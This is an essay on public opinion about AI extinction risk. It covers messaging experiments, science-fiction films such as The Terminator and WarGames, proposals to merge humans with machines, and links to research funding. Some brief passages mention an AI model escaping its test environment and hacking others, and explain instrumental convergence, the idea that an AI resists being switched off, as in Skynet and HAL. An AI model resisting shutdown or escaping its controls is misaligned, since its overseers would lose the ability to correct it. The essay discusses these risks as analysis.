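Participants rated the impact of existential harms about the same as that of present ones. They probably gave every serious harm a high mark, and a ten-point scale left little room to rate human extinction above biased software. I put more weight on the ratings of capability and likelihood, where participants consistently rated present harms higher than existential ones and never became less concerned about present harms.

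Participants in an experiment can rate both extinction and present harms as serious dangers, but regulators with limited staff and editors with one front page have to prioritize. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that the experiments are evidence against the claim that talk of extinction simply distracts individuals from present harms, but points out that they leave open how it affects funding, expertise and regulators' attention. One argument about institutions is that such talk distracts from present harms by increasing hype and investment. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT attracted the investment, which then increased worry about extinction.

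### Jobs, children and the end of humanity

Some campaigners who take the risk of extinction from AI seriously have concluded that they should talk about other issues. In October 2025, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 messages in a survey of 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each respondent completed 15 rounds, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time.

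Jobs did best, followed by children, and existential risk came last overall. It ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

This method ranks messages well, but one of them has to come last even if all 18 are effective. The survey had no control group that saw no messages, and it asked people which messages they preferred without measuring whether anyone later signed a petition or contacted a politician. Three messages are also a small sample of a theme. One message about an AI therapist lowered the average for mental health, so three different warnings about extinction might have done better or worse.

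Trippenbach and colleagues work for the Seismic Foundation and other organisations, and their stated aim is to mobilise the public behind AI regulation. They believe the risk of extinction is real, so they had little reason to want warnings about it to fail, which makes the result more credible. But Seismic's earlier research had suggested that jobs and relationships were the best themes, so the test also supported a strategy they favoured.

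Warnings of extinction can still have a place in a longer message. In July and August 2026, Engagious tested messages on focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women (*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests*, 2026). The most successful story began with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, moved on to the OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and hacked others, and ended with future catastrophe. Perhaps the earlier steps make the last one easier to believe. Focus groups can't show whether the order made the difference, or whether participants still held the same view the next day.

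A public talk gives a speaker much more time to make the argument. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He talked for about 13 minutes, discussed objections for 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, and then took questions. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) compared the answers 89 audience members gave before and after the event.

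The average estimated probability that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction, or something similarly permanent and severe, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 didn't change their answer, 29 raised it and six lowered it. Estimates rose by an average of 12 points among those who had heard only a little about the argument and three points among those who had heard a great deal. Of ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

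Kestin and Soares had no control group of similar people who answered the same questions twice but heard something else in between, so they could not separate the effect of the arguments from that of the setting. Audience members may have raised their estimates because they were sitting among worried people, or because they could guess which answer the speaker hoped for, though the survey was anonymous. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, including any who walked out unconvinced. The organisers also asked about prior familiarity only at the end, when an hour of argument may have changed how much people thought they had known.

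The audience was also unusual. They had chosen to attend a talk about everyone dying, and before it began they already put the risk at about 50%. The median AI researcher in a 2023 survey answered 5% to a similar question. The two people on stage also wrote the study, though they acknowledge many of its weaknesses. Even so, most of this receptive audience did not change their views after an hour of argument.

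### One exposure and years of coverage

Most of these experiments lasted only a few minutes, while people who follow the news read hundreds of stories over many years, forget most of them and come across opposing views in between.

Some of the effect lasts. Coppock's *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects* examined 18 experiments that questioned the same people again later, and found that about half of the average effect remained after ten days. The effects of new information lasted longer than those of framing. This suggests that the effects of the 2020 sentences, which contain almost no information, would fade faster than those of the mock articles. *Getting real*, a framing experiment with 625 participants, found surprisingly persistent effects up to two weeks later, especially among people with a moderate knowledge of politics. *How long do news framing effects last?*,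 a 2016 review of such studies, concludes that durability depends heavily on whether people also encounter competing frames, as most readers of news about AI do.

Suppose, for a rough calculation, that an alarming sentence lowers support by 0.09 points, as it may have done in 2020, and that the effect halves every ten days. Reading one such sentence every ten days would then lower support by 0.09 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …), which never exceeds 0.18 points. Reading one every day would eventually lower it by about 1.3 points, a third of the whole scale, if each new sentence had as much effect as the first.

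The effect of one warning about AI almost certainly doesn't repeat in full with each new warning, because warnings lose their novelty and hopeful stories counteract them. But a small effect in the laboratory could still mean either a trivial or a very large effect over the long term. To find out which, researchers would have to send people stories every week for months and vary how often the stories contradict one another.

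Experiments that test a single exposure can understate or overstate the effect of news. Everyone in the 2020 control group had already lived through years of news and films about AI, so the experiment measured only the effect of one more sentence. But participants have to read what researchers give them, while newspaper readers can stop at the headline. Hou and colleagues also excluded people who failed a reading test. In *Real, but Limited*, Amsalem and Zoizner (2020) pooled 138 experiments on political framing and concluded that its effects are real but limited. The experiments on AI fit that conclusion fairly well.

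### Do the 2020 results still hold?

People who now use a chatbot every day can compare an article with their own experience, so a sentence in a survey may influence them less. Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025), in *Trust, experience, and innovation*, found that previous chatbot use was one of the main factors associated with how concerned Americans were about AI. This association does not show that users are harder to persuade.

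Politics could also weaken framing. *Framing Effects* describes a 2015 study by Bechtel and colleagues of voters during a bitter Swiss referendum on immigration. Voters moved closer to their own party's position whichever side a message supported. American opinion on regulating AI doesn't yet divide along party lines, but if it did, a frightening article might mostly strengthen readers' existing views.

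Opinion could still change in 2024, when the mock articles moved it far more than the 2020 sentences had. The articles were also much longer, so the larger effect doesn't mean that people have become easier to persuade. A new survey with the old wording would be a cheap way to find out whether they have.

I expect the alarming sentence to affect readers differently now, though I'm unsure how. In 2020 the claim that AI "could spell the end of humanity" sounded like a film trailer. Three years later the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A reader in 2026 may find the claim more believable because of that statement, or may have heard it too often to react.

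*Support for AI Development* (Jones, 2024) describes an automated system that polls American adults every day on whether they support further development of AI and publishes the results. Daily results could show whether support falls after a big news story and how soon it recovers, among people who chose what to read. Because researchers can't assign the news at random, other events in the same week could also explain the change.

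## Science fiction in the argument over AI risk

People who warn that AI could wipe out humanity often hear that they got the idea from a film. The journalist Matthew Yglesias (2022), in *The case for Terminator analogies*, quotes a version of this criticism from the BBC, which compared *The Terminator* with *Jaws*, a film that left many people with inaccurate ideas about sharks. Edward Grefenstette, then a researcher at Facebook, told the BBC that an uncontrollable, all-powerful AI was "not going to happen".

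This charge is that films cause people's fear of AI and that the fear is excessive. The evidence for the first claim is weak, since few people mention films when they explain their fears, and reminding them of films hardly changes their opinions. Even if films did cause the fear, it could still be justified. We know that fear of sharks is excessive because records show that sharks kill very few people. There is no comparable record for superintelligence, so a critic has to show in some other way that the danger is small. The BBC's main argument was that AI could do little more than play board games and recognise faces, which is no longer true.

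Asking who thought of the danger first doesn't help settle the argument over AI risk. I. J. Good described the intelligence explosion nineteen years before *The Terminator*, but Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.* had already depicted robots exterminating humanity.

Experts who argue about extinction mostly disagree about what will happen and what would cause it. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to extract the reasoning of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast. They compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk and found contradictory conclusions in 82% of them. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can permanently control a superintelligence, agree about the current state of the technology and that extinction would be unacceptable. They disagree about how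 fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. Evidence on either point should matter to listeners whether or not they have seen *The Terminator*. But Koçak and colleagues reconstructed the guests' arguments, including unstated premises, and these may not match the private reasoning behind the guests' opinions, so a film may still have made one forecast feel more natural than another.

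### Fictional evidence

Some of the sharpest complaints about these films come from people who think the danger is real. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007) that when he brought up advanced AI, more than half the time the first response mentioned *Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots. He thought people were treating these stories as historical cases, though he didn't accuse them of believing the stories were true. Someone who hears about a very smart AI and asks, "But didn't that lead to nuclear war in *The Terminator*?" is reasoning as if the war had happened on another planet.

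A story can't serve as an example of what AI would do, because its author invented the outcome. It is also a poor forecast, because a novelist has to choose one line of events and fill in the details, while a forecaster can assign probabilities to many possibilities and admit to not knowing. Yudkowsky parodied fiction written like a forecast, with a hero whose weapon is a titanium sword with 30% probability and an iron crowbar with 20%.

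Each added detail makes a scenario less likely, and Yudkowsky put this in terms of bits of evidence, each of which doubles the odds that a claim is true. If the full plot of *The Matrix*, in which machines keep people in capsules, is so specific that it starts with odds of one to 2<sup>100</sup>, or about one to 10<sup>30</sup>, then 98 bits of evidence raise the odds to one to four. Six more bits raise them to 16 to one, a probability of about 94%. Almost all the evidence is needed just to make the scenario worth considering, and a debate that starts by asking whether *The Matrix* will come true skips that step.

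The numbers are only illustrative, and the argument is weaker when the question is vaguer. Someone who asks whether AI will be "like the Terminator" may only be asking whether a machine could turn on its makers, which isn't a 100-bit claim.

Yudkowsky argued that viewers who have seen a few Borg form a category from them, and then expect anyone with a brain-computer interface to be cold and to walk with heavy mechanical steps. He said they ask whether the future will contain Borg and forget to ask why a link to a computer would make anybody less kind. He caught himself making a similar mistake in a discussion of whether such interfaces would make people much more intelligent. Somebody mentioned a character in one of Vinge's novels who had the most advanced technology but didn't seem very powerful. Yudkowsky replied indignantly that the character had lost most of his hardware, and then realised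 that he was defending a fictional character as if he were real.

His psychological claim is less secure than his logical one. He cited experiments in which a glimpse of a single word changed people's estimates, and asked how much damage a two-hour film could do. Other researchers later repeated many experiments of that kind and did not get the same results. In 2020, a picture of a Terminator by itself had no measurable effect on support for AI.

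### Good-story bias

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described an error he called good-story bias. People who judge which futures are realistic partly by what they have seen on screen will overestimate how likely the ones that make good stories are. Bostrom asked when anyone had last seen a film in which humanity suddenly goes extinct, without warning and without a successor. He wrote that this may be much more probable than heroes driving off an army of robots, but that it "wouldn't be much fun to watch".

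Bostrom concluded that people who correct for this bias should lower their estimate of dramatic disasters and raise their estimate of dull ones, and that the total risk might go up. A sceptic who dismisses extinction because it sounds like a film has made only half of the correction. But Bostrom only supposed that fiction shapes these judgements, and he called the research on how people misjudge risk ambiguous. The Budapest students pictured a machine takeover vividly without expecting one soon, so a vivid story doesn't always make an event seem likely.

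Good-story bias and the problem of fictional evidence are reasons not to treat science fiction as evidence either for or against AI risk. If studios would have been equally likely to make *The Terminator* whether or not advanced AI is dangerous, the film's existence doesn't change the odds of danger, so it can neither support a warning nor discredit one. People who expect a takeover only because the idea feels familiar should become less confident, but those who expect one because of an argument about how AI systems acquire goals have no such reason to. Critics of that argument need to find a fault in it.

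A film about a machine that outgrows its makers is perhaps slight evidence that the risk is real, because screenwriters look for plots that audiences will find believable, and this one is believable for good reasons. But anyone can examine those reasons directly, and the film provides no further evidence once they have.

### The Terminator dispute

In March 2021 Yglesias played a clip from *Terminator 2* to Kelsey Piper, a journalist who writes about AI risk, and asked whether the danger was real. Piper answered that it didn't look much like the films, and that robots with "a deep loathing for humanity" had made the subject seem ridiculous. The blogger skluug (2022), in *AI risk is like Terminator; stop saying it's not*, thought a more honest answer would have been yes, because AI may become more powerful than people and may not share their goals. Those two possibilities explain both why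 the films are plausible and why people worry.

skluug also checked what happens in the films. Skynet doesn't hate anyone. In the first film it decides that all people are a threat, and in the second its operators panic and try to switch it off, so it fights back. This is close to what AI safety researchers call instrumental convergence, the idea that an AI with almost any goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, since it can't achieve the goal once it is off. HAL turns on the crew in *2001* for much the same reason.

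The films leave out superintelligence almost entirely. Humans and machines fight on roughly equal terms because the plot needs a real contest. In this respect, skluug suggests, the real danger is "worse than Terminator".

Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum, where the post attracted a lot of attention, raised better objections than the ones it answered. In a follow-up, skluug called the failure to deal with the robots the most glaring hole in the argument. One reader pointed out that the films put the danger in androids, although an intelligent system wouldn't need a body. Another wrote that for every ten minutes on the real problem, the films "spend three hours undermining the message", because people keep beating the machines in physical fights. A third warned that engineers and officials might conclude that campaigners had got their worries from films. skluug accepted much of this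 and withdrew the claim that rejecting the film comparison was dishonest, but still preferred that comparison to Piper's, which used the tobacco company Philip Morris and might leave listeners with no picture at all.

Yglesias agreed with skluug, provided people make clear that they mean Skynet, which stays mostly offscreen, and not Arnold Schwarzenegger with a shotgun. He also thought the films were good on politics. In *Terminator 2* the heroes blow up the company that would have built Skynet, but in the third film they learn that they only delayed it, because competing armies keep funding such research. He took the annoyance of complacent AI researchers as evidence that worried ones should embrace the films, which is a poor argument because sceptics could equally be annoyed at having to answer a silly question. In that case, the films would be making the worry look silly too.

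The two sides were partly arguing about different things. The Terminator comparison is more accurate about motives than its critics tend to admit, but misleading about what a takeover would look like. Both sides had only anecdotes about whether it persuades anyone. One forum member who often explained AI risk to newcomers reported that mentioning the Terminator made the danger feel more real to them and no less plausible. Another proposed testing different messages on focus groups. Campaigners have since done this, but with stories about jobs and escaped AI models rather than Skynet.

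### Campaigners against killer robots

Campaigners against autonomous weapons had earlier chosen a name that evoked science fiction, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. When the campaign began in 2013, a writer at *Forbes* accused it of "scare tactics". Carpenter's survey that year found that the "killer robots" label made almost no difference to how Americans felt about the weapons. In a reply to a reader on the academic blog Duck of Minerva, she wrote that, judging from her conversations with campaigners, they had always meant the label mainly to attract the media. She added that this seemed to have worked.

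Carpenter (2016), in *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus*, looked more closely at the part science fiction plays in such a campaign. Scholars had often asserted that popular culture and global policy are connected but had rarely checked this by observation, so she interviewed leading campaigners in depth and took part in the campaign's main events.

Campaigners who want to look serious have a reason to play down scaremongering in interviews, so it is valuable that Carpenter was present at the events. In public, at least, the campaigners did draw comparisons with fiction. In 2014 Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch, who coordinated the campaign, published one article headed "Science Fiction May Become Reality with Killer Robots" and another praising the messages of the *RoboCop* remake.

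### Merging as a way to stay safe

Some people who take the danger seriously propose merging humans with machines, a remedy that also appears in the stories. Musk argues that people already depend on computers but exchange information with them slowly, through fingers and screens. He says a fast enough brain-computer interface would create a symbiosis and keep people from being left behind.

Sam Altman (2017) argued in *The Merge*, written while he was helping to run OpenAI, that people will build something smarter than themselves unless they destroy themselves first. He predicted that two species that both want to dominate the planet will come into conflict, so everyone should want "one team" whose members care about each other. He called a merge of people and machines "probably our best-case scenario", and said it could involve electrodes in the brain, or people could "just become really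 close friends with a chatbot".

The second option is not strictly merging, since friends don't think as one. The premise about conflict also assumes that AI will want to dominate, which is the "us against them" picture that Yudkowsky blamed on films. Merging isn't needed for peace if AI doesn't want to dominate, and if it does, it is hard to see why it would accept a weaker partner. Hudson (2017) made this objection on a personal blog soon after the essay appeared, writing that the plan assumes "the machines will want to bring us with them".

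Altman's examples also raise doubts about whether humans would stay in control of a merger with machines. He thought the merge had already begun, and as evidence he wrote that phones "control us", that social media feeds determine how people feel, and that he had been badly addicted to the Internet.

A faster link wouldn't solve this problem, because even an implant a thousand times faster would leave the brain thinking at the same speed. In 2024 Neuralink's first patient was still slightly slower with the implant than the company's engineers were with a mouse. If the AI in a linked pair did nearly all the reasoning, the person could insist on approving every decision, but the pair would then be slower than an AI working alone, and its competitors would be tempted to drop the approvals. Armed forces have felt this temptation for decades. In MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie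 'WarGames' Inspired Ronald Reagan's Cybersecurity Policies*, a screenwriter recalls General James Hartinger, who ran American air defence, complaining that the Department of Defense was always trying to get humans "out of the loop" so that it could move faster.

If the person stops approving decisions, the outcome depends entirely on the AI's goals. People would have to solve the alignment problem, which is how to give an AI goals that are safe for humans, before they could safely connect one to their brains. A two-way link would make a mistake worse because it would give a badly aligned AI direct access to the person who was supposed to restrain it. The argument does not rely on the story of the garbage collector in *Ghost in the Shell*, which is not evidence for it.

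Kurzweil would say there will be no separate AI to fear, because people will extend their own minds with it. But on his own schedule, AI becomes superintelligent in the 2030s, while people fully merge with it only by 2045. For much of that time, superintelligent AI would exist alongside people who had not merged with it or had only begun to. Merging might improve life afterwards, but it can't protect people from a superintelligence that arrives before they merge.

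Implants would have to develop unusually fast to change that order. Neuralink took four and a half years to get from Musk's 2019 presentation to a first patient, and being able to move a cursor would not help anyone keep up with a superintelligence. Implant companies have plenty of investors, but nobody can speed up the wait to find out whether a device is still safe after years in a brain. Most people would also have to agree to an implant, and most Americans have told Pew they would refuse one.

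AI could speed up the work by designing better implants, but people would then be trusting an AI they had not merged with to design the device meant to protect them from it.

Bostrom made a more modest suggestion in 2002. His list of technologies that might reduce many risks at once included intelligence augmentation, since smarter people might handle every other danger better. He also said it might be important to reach superintelligence through uploading instead of AI. Neither proposal requires a person to share control with a machine, so both are easier to defend than Altman's. But they work only if they come before superhuman AI, and AI has advanced much faster than either.

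The best argument for merging with machines may be that the alternatives are bad too. *Humanity's Next Leap*, an essay on AI policy from Hyperdimensional, argues that effective limits on AI would take unprecedented government surveillance and coercion. The writer expects people to "roll the dice", and hopes that faster "fusion of man and machine" will help them keep their grasp on the world. This is a reason to hope merging works and to fund research on it, but it isn't evidence that merging would work in time.

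Altman now describes a gentler process. TechRadar reported that he wrote in 2025 that "the merge happens slowly", and in May 2026 he wrote that OpenAI wanted to build tools to "augment and elevate people". The Nation (2026) contrasted the later statement with his 2017 essay, where he wrote that humans might serve as a "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence. A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer and is then no longer needed.

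### Reagan and *WarGames*

In *WarGames* a teenager breaks into the computers of NORAD, the North American air defence command, thinking he has found a game, and nearly starts a nuclear war. President Reagan watched it at Camp David on 4 June 1983, the day after its release. Four days later he described the plot to a room of officials and members of Congress, and asked General John Vessey, the country's highest-ranking military officer, whether it could happen. A week later Vessey replied that "the problem is much worse than you think". In September 1984, after 15 months of studies and meetings, Reagan signed NSDD-145, a directive on computer security.

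This account comes from the journalist Fred Kaplan's book *Dark Territory*, which MEL Magazine quotes at length. Given the sequence of events, the film probably brought the subject to the president's attention, but it is much less clear that the film determined what the government did.

Officials had been working on the problem for years. *In 1976, NSA Was Tasked to Help Secure Private Communications* (Aftergood, 2012) describes a Ford administration directive that had the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, help protect private networks from Soviet eavesdropping. The text of NSDD-145 published by FAS refers to an existing policy on telecommunications security. The copy at the Reagan Library gives its purpose as defence against "the hostile intelligence threat", which means foreign spies rather than teenage hackers. Don Latham, a former NSA official, drafted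 NSDD-145 and put his old agency in charge of securing the nation's computers. The film explains neither that decision nor Congress's later decision to pass a law taking the power away.

The film's writers had consulted Willis Ware, a computer scientist who had warned the Pentagon about intruders for years without success. Ware told them that officers often left a way into supposedly closed systems so that they could work from home at weekends. One of the writers, Lawrence Lasker, had known the Reagans since childhood and arranged the Camp David screening through Nancy Reagan. An expert's warning thus reached the president through a family friend, a route that most screenwriters did not have.

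Mark Weinberg, a press aide who was at the screening, says it is "just not true" that films influenced Reagan's policies. But he is talking about the Soviet Union and nuclear weapons, and he confirms that Reagan brought up *WarGames* with members of Congress. The film's influence on Congress is easier to see. Committees watched clips from it while considering the first federal laws against hacking, and someone there described it as a realistic picture of the threat. But lawmakers who already wanted such a law would have had good reason to show an exciting clip.

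*WarGames* also has a plot about a military computer that has taken over the launch decision from humans. The policies people credit to the film deal with hacking, not that danger.

### Biden and *Mission: Impossible*

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that required leading AI developers to share the results of safety tests with the government. An Associated Press report, *Biden signing new AI order requiring agencies and tech industry to quickly* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023), mentioned that Biden had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David. The film's villain is a rogue AI called the Entity, which sinks a submarine in the opening minutes. Bruce Reed, an aide who watched it with him, said that if Biden "hadn't already been concerned" about AI, "he saw plenty more to worry about".

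The claim became stronger as other outlets repeated it. Fortune (2023) wrote that the film "helped inspire" the order. The A.V. Club's headline, *Joe Biden apparently started taking AI seriously after watching Mission*, went further and reversed the meaning of Reed's remark, which presupposed that Biden was already concerned.

The dates don't support the headline, because Biden was taking AI seriously before the film opened. He had met the heads of four AI companies in May and a group of researchers in June, and the film came out on 11 July, according to WFMK (2023), a Michigan radio station. On 21 July the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) announced that his administration was already developing an executive order. Boak and O'Brien don't date the Camp David screening, so Biden may have seen the film before or after that announcement.

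Boak and O'Brien also describe influences that match the order much better than the film does. Biden had seen fake images of himself and his dog, and had heard software imitate a voice after three seconds of recording. This led him to prioritize labelling AI-generated content, as the order did. The record doesn't show whether the film strengthened his concern or gave Reed a good anecdote.

### "Super Intelligence" in government

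In 2026 the American government adopted a term from this dispute and changed its meaning. An executive order of 29 September told federal agencies to call all AI "Super Intelligence". The legal definition of AI stayed the same, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). An agency's translation software can now be called Super Intelligence, although it is not close to superintelligence in the usual sense.

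That same month Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. The bill uses "superintelligence" for systems that do not yet exist. However, it would also outlaw AI with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal department for AI. The magazine *Reason* argued that it would criminalise AI that people already use.

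The two uses of "superintelligence" are easy to confuse. A voter who knows that the government calls all AI "Super Intelligence" may think that a bill against superintelligence would ban chatbots, and may answer a pollster with that in mind. Films probably had little influence on the word, which comes from writers such as Bostrom. The closest phrase in the first *Terminator* film is "a new order of intelligence".

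### Commissioning different stories

Several organisations are trying to change the stories told about AI. The Future of Life Institute, which has long objected to Terminator pictures, runs a competition for teams to imagine good futures with AI. Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* describes some of the entries, including one about a world where a central AI shares out goods fairly and one about digital nations without territory. The institute has also worked with Hollywood, Health & Society, which advises screenwriters, on a contest for television scripts about fair uses of AI. The contest was first held in 2022.

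Emilia Javorsky, who directs the institute's work on futures, says that people can't steer towards a future they haven't imagined. This fits the imagination gap that Vicsek and Pinter described. But Scientific American reports no measurement of the contests' effect on beliefs, and entrants who already want to write about friendly AI don't need persuading. The magazine also cites the survey by Nader and colleagues as showing that entertainment strongly shapes views of AI, but the survey can't show whether the entertainment or the views came first.

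The most relevant experiment used *Robot & Frank*, a friendly film of the kind these organisations want more of. The results suggest that new stories might help people imagine a future, as Javorsky hopes, without making them want it.

People who cite asteroid films as a precedent have a similar problem with evidence. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom skluug quotes, credits *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* with helping to win political support for tracking asteroids. Scientists who advised on the two films hoped to make the danger seem less laughable, and they may well have succeeded. But Ord also mentions that people had just watched a comet hit Jupiter on the news, so the scientists had a real collision to point to.

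Yglesias would prefer a popular film to an instructive one. He suggested adapting Asimov's detective novel *The Caves of Steel*, so that journalists would have a reason to explain why its three laws of robotics wouldn't keep anyone safe. A studio would be more likely to pay for that than for a film about a contented society with nothing to fear. Even in the television contest, one of the winning scripts is set in a town where AI serves every resident equally well but has a plot that begins with a murder.

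## How stories of merging reach research budgets

A story about merging could affect research funding by changing what the public wants, and voters could then push legislators and agencies to spend more or less. It could also directly influence a founder, donor or scientist, who could spend or raise money without asking the public. The first route takes several steps, any of which can fail. The second needs only one person with a lot of money, so it is easier to believe, but it is hard to test because founders can explain their decisions however they like.

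### Voters and public money

In the March 2020 survey that Bingaman and colleagues used for their experiment on pictures and wording, 46% of Americans who used a voice assistant such as Siri or Alexa supported public funding for AI research, compared with 37% of non-users, according to the University of Delaware's *New survey finds science fiction one of many factors* (2020). Almost half of the sample used an assistant, so overall support was probably a little over 40%. People who like technology are more likely to buy a voice assistant, so the gap doesn't show that using one increases support for funding.

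More people wanted AI developed than wanted to pay for it. Among users of voice assistants, 63% favoured developing AI, compared with 51% of non-users. Distrust may partly explain the reluctance to pay, as only 35% trusted the federal government to develop and use AI. But 73% trusted university researchers, who receive much of the public research money, so more people might have supported funding if the question had mentioned universities.

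According to the University of Delaware, 67% of people who often watched science fiction favoured developing AI, against 55% of those who never watched it. If frightening films reduced research budgets through public opinion, we would expect frequent viewers to be less supportive. However, this is a simple comparison of two groups, and in the follow-up interviews viewing did not predict any change in support. The university doesn't break down support for public funding in the same way, which would be more useful here.

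Pollsters have since asked far more about limits than about budgets. The 2026 polls by Quinnipiac and the AI Policy Institute covered pauses, bans and safety standards. People who want safety standards may not want taxpayers to fund safety research, and the answers don't show what amount they would support. Because so few voters treat AI as a top issue, a legislator probably risks few votes by raising or cutting an AI research budget.

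Public budgets also change for reasons unrelated to anybody's hopes or fears. The BRAIN Initiative, the American government's main programme for developing tools to study the brain, received $680 million in 2023 and $321 million in 2025. Its funding fell because the extra money that a 2016 law had supplied on a fixed schedule ran out.

### Grey goo and Frankenstein foods

Nanotechnology is the best precedent for a research field linked to a famous doomsday scenario. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler warned that tiny self-copying machines might multiply until they consumed all life on Earth, an outcome that became known as grey goo. The computer scientist Bill Joy revived the fear in *Wired* in 2000, and in Michael Crichton's 2002 novel *Prey*, a swarm of such machines hunts people in the desert.

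American federal spending on nanotechnology kept growing, from $464 million in 2001 to about $1.9 billion in 2010. In December 2003, a year after *Prey* came out, Congress passed a law to support the field and authorised roughly $3.7 billion over four years. Few people would have known enough about nanotechnology to object. In a 2004 British survey for the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering, only 29% of the public said they had heard of it.

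The nightmare scenario did influence the wording of the 2003 law. The law required the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, to study the responsible development of nanotechnology, including machines that copy themselves. It also required the programme to consider ethical concerns about enhancing human intelligence and about "artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity". Kurzweil had testified to the House Science Committee that April, so this language most likely came from a small circle of futurists and their critics rather than from public alarm.

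Federal spending on research into the environmental and health effects of nanotechnology rose from about $35 million in 2005 to about $90 million in 2010, or from 3% of the federal nanotechnology budget to 5%. Most of these studies were about whether ordinary nanoparticles harm lungs, fish or soil, not about grey goo. The chemist Vicki Colvin, who testified at the same hearing as Kurzweil, urged Congress to pay for research on risks so that nanotechnology would not face the public backlash that genetically modified crops had.

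Molecular manufacturing may have lost funding because of the grey goo story. Drexler, who proposed it, argued in *Nanotechnology: From Feynman to Funding* (2004) that the leaders of nanotechnology disowned the idea partly to distance themselves from grey goo. He had an obvious interest in this explanation. Prominent chemists also said that his machines couldn't work, and a funding agency that believed them would have needed no other reason to refuse. Still, his account suggests that a frightening story can redirect money without frightening the public, because scientists who worry about public reaction can drop research that sounds like the story.

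The public did hold up genetically modified food. European newspapers wrote about "Frankenstein foods" in the late 1990s, shops removed modified ingredients, and the European Union authorised no new modified crops between late 1998 and 2004. Companies responded. In a 2003 survey for the European Commission, Lheureux and colleagues found that 61% of the private firms that answered had cancelled research projects on modified organisms in the previous four years, which they blamed on unclear law and uncertain markets. In 2012 the chemical company BASF moved its plant science headquarters from Germany to North Carolina.

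Private research shrank, but governments funded a good deal of safety research. Between 2001 and 2010, the European Union spent about €200 million on 50 projects concerning genetically modified organisms, much of it to study their safety. Britain spent about £6 million on large field trials that compared the effects of modified and ordinary crops on farmland wildlife.

The British government had assured people that beef was safe to eat, then admitted in 1996 that "mad cow disease" had probably killed some of them, so shoppers had a recent reason to distrust official reassurance about food. Headline writers took their name for the worry from Frankenstein, but it would be a mistake to credit Mary Shelley with causing it.

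The two cases differ in what the public could refuse. Shoppers can refuse to buy genetically modified tomato paste, and the supermarket will see the drop in sales within a week, but consumers don't buy basic research in nanotechnology. Brain implants for healthy people would be much more like the tomato paste. If most Americans still refuse implants when companies start selling them, investors will find out before Congress does.

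### Films that work as prototypes

The second route starts with people who already want to build something. Kirby (2010), in *The Future Is Now*, introduced the term "diegetic prototype" for a technology that looks feasible and desirable to build because a fiction shows it working. "Diegesis" is film scholars' word for the fictional world. While a real prototype is expensive and often breaks, a fictional one works because the writers make it work, and the audience sees ordinary characters use it without surprise.

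Kirby begins with *Threshold*, a 1981 film in which a surgeon gives a young woman a permanent artificial heart. Robert Jarvik designed the prop and modelled it on his own Jarvik-7. In 1982, surgeons in Utah implanted a real Jarvik-7 in a patient. The film's doctors keep promising the woman that she will be the "same person" with a machine in her chest. A participant in the Royal Society's discussions of brain implants wanted a similar assurance. Kirby shows what the film's medical advisers hoped to achieve, but has no data on whether viewers became more willing to accept an artificial heart.

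*The Lawnmower Man* (1992) is the closest of Kirby's cases to a story about merging. A scientist uses virtual reality to raise the intelligence of a gardener called Jobe, who eventually leaves his body for a computer network and tries to take over the world's machines. The director, Brett Leonard, was a virtual reality enthusiast who wanted to show audiences what the technology might become, because real systems were still crude. His horror plot annoyed many other enthusiasts. According to Kirby, the film's success was a key part of how Leonard raised venture capital for L-Squared Entertainment, a company set up to develop interactive entertainment.

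The evidence for this is mainly Leonard's own account, and investors may simply have wanted to back a director with a hit. Kirby gives the film's worldwide takings as $150 million, but the usual figure is $32.5 million, on a budget of about $10 million. If the case does show influence, it counts against the idea that dark stories scare investors away, because the film's villain is a man enhanced by the technology that Leonard went on to sell.

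In *Minority Report* (2002), Tom Cruise's character sorts through computer files by moving his gloved hands in the air. The engineer John Underkoffler had worked on interactive technology for his doctorate at MIT before the filmmakers hired him, and he treated the film as a research project. He developed a full language of gestures, drawing on sign language, police commands and air traffic signals, and made training videos for the actors. He also suggested the moment when the hero reaches out to shake someone's hand and accidentally sweeps his data into a corner of the screen. The mistake makes the system look real, and potential buyers can infer from it that the sensors are very good.

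After *Minority Report* came out, companies asked Underkoffler whether the system existed and whether they could pay him to build it. These enquiries led to funding for his firm, Oblong Industries, and then to a development contract with the defence company Raytheon. This evidence is better than Leonard's because the companies asked about a particular device on screen. But it still comes from Underkoffler, who had a product to sell, and it shows only that he found customers through the film for an invention he had already begun. Technology journalists have since credited the film with many devices, including some that have no connection with it, so its reputation for influence is now partly unfounded.

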